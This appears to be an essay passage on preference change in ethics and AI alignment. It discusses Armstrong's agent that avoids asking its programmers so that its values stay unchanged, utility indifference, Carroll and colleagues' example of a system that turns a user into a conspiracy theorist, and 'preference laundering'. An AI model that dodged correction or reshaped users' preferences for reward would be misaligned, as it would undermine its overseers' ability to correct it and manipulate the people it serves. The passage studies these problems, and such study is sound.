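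The trick works only if we check for objections after each step. If Marco has to approve only after the change, the preference adjustment machine passes easily, because its users can't wish for anything else. If he has to approve beforehand, Ana may not tamper with his objections, but he is then tied to his present view of which changes are good. This is a smaller version of the problem with freezing. Voorhoeve's artist thinks life as a banker is bad before the change and good afterwards, so whether he approves depends on when we ask him.

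Ana could require approval both before and after the change. This excludes an offer that Derek Parfit imagined and Zinke quotes. Someone will inject you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for more of it, and will supply as much as you need. You would have a strong desire and satisfy it every day, but hardly anyone would agree to the first injection. Unfortunately, the requirement also excludes talking the teenager out of being a pop star, because she doesn't want that now, even if she would be grateful at thirty.

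### Having no stake in which preferences arise

St. Jules favours a different solution, on which satisfying preferences is good but creating satisfied preferences is neither good nor bad in itself. One version counts only preferences that exist whatever we choose. Marco already wants to teach, so the frustration of that wish counts against the dinners. He would love the restaurant only because of the dinners, so satisfying that new preference doesn't count in their favour.

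Taken strictly, this version also ignores new preferences that go unsatisfied. Ana could give Marco a craving for something that nobody can supply, and his frustration wouldn't count against her. If we instead counted the frustration of new preferences but not their satisfaction, a new desire would be harmless at best, and a parent who taught a child to love music would only have given the child a way to be disappointed. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, examines several ways of stating the view that only satisfying existing desires benefits a person, and argues that all of them have significant drawbacks. On views like this, creating future people for the sake of their satisfied preferences has no value, so St. Jules expects preventing human extinction to have lower priority.

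Researchers met the same problem when they tried to design machines that learn what to value. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, used an agent that thinks it equally likely that the right thing to produce is cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. Suppose it judges everything by its present, evenly divided values. A cake is then worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths are worth ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will end up doing one or the other with equal probability, so

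asking = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1
not asking = 1.5.

It therefore doesn't ask, and causes three deaths. If it instead judges each outcome by the values it would have after the answer, asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. People do this too, as when Ana doesn't ask Marco what he wants for his birthday because she has already bought him something and suspects he would name something else.

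Armstrong's remedy, which he called conservation of expected ethics, requires that the agent's actions not change, on average, how likely it thinks each set of values is to be right. An agent that knows it would be told "cake" if it asked must therefore already believe that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking. Armstrong strengthened the condition to cover answers that mix facts with values, such as "the right one is whichever is harder to make". He admitted that it wasn't clear how to build such an agent.

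He therefore also proposed a cruder solution, which makes an agent indifferent to having its values changed. When its utility function changes from u to v, it gets

v − (the expected value of v after the change) + (the expected value of u without the change).

Suppose Ana expects a utility of 4 if she goes on helping Marco to teach, and 10 if he switches to wanting the restaurant. If he switches, we subtract 10 from her utility and add 4. She expects 4 in either case, so she has no reason to persuade him to switch. Since the adjustment is a fixed amount, it doesn't affect her choices after he switches, and she will help him with the restaurant as well as she can.

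Indifference also has drawbacks, which Armstrong acknowledged. Until the switch, the agent acts as if it will never happen. Ana would sell the restaurant's ovens today for slightly better textbooks, even if she knew that Marco would want to cook tomorrow. She might not keep his phone number, since she gains nothing by hearing that he has changed his mind. We could make her want to learn what he wants, but then she would no longer be indifferent.

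### Eight ways to judge the same influence

By 2024, recommendation systems and chatbots had made the question practical. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI system whose actions can change how a person evaluates things. In one example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one scores +100. The running totals are −100, 0 and 100, so over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total of Bob's satisfaction at each moment does better by converting him than by leaving him alone.

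Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for such a system.

| Standard | How it judges the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each moment by what the person then wants | Often rewards changing Bob |
| Final | Everything by what he wants at the end | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial | Everything by what he wants at the start | Can lock those wants in |
| Natural shifts | By what he would have wanted without the system | Gives up on helping him improve on that |
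| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but his wants must develop as they would have without the system | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | Only by the next step | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged | By one set of wants chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | The system must do at least as well as inaction by every set of wants he could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

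Applying the initial standard can even turn people against the wants it starts from. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him, even though he would be unhappy at every step.

All eight standards can take full account of how a person's wants change, and seven of them are utility functions over histories, sometimes with a constraint. So neither including Bob's changing wants in the description of what happens nor assigning numbers to them determines which of those wants should count. If we replace the conspiracy theories with difficult music that Bob hates at first and then loves, the model stays the same, but many people would now approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues concluded that designers face a trade-off between doing too little and making contestable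 judgements about which influence is acceptable.

Later papers study this influence in more settings. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system that seems to serve a user's wishes gradually shifts those wishes towards what suits its owners. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the analysis from one user to whole populations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a model of the kind that developers use to score an AI assistant's answers during training. On 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, the model sometimes scored a disempowering answer above alternatives that weren't disempowering, possibly because people like such answers in the short term. But it didn't strongly favour them, and the prompts weren't typical of ordinary use.

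Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the standard of unambiguous benefit because inaction always passes it. They regard influence on people's preferences as normal and unavoidable, and think a system should promote a person's well-being within limits. For example, it must not create too much conflict between the person's passing wants and deeper values, or leave the person looking back at the end and wishing things had gone differently in some readily available way. Its influence must also stay within bounds that prevent manipulation.

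The test of looking back would, on its own, approve the preference adjustment machine. A system could also end a conflict between a want and a value by removing the value. Preventing such changes therefore depends largely on the bounds on influence, but the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it was good. Marco may want to teach only because one remarkable teacher changed what he cared about, and a limit strict enough to rule out Ana's dinners might also have ruled out that teacher's lessons.
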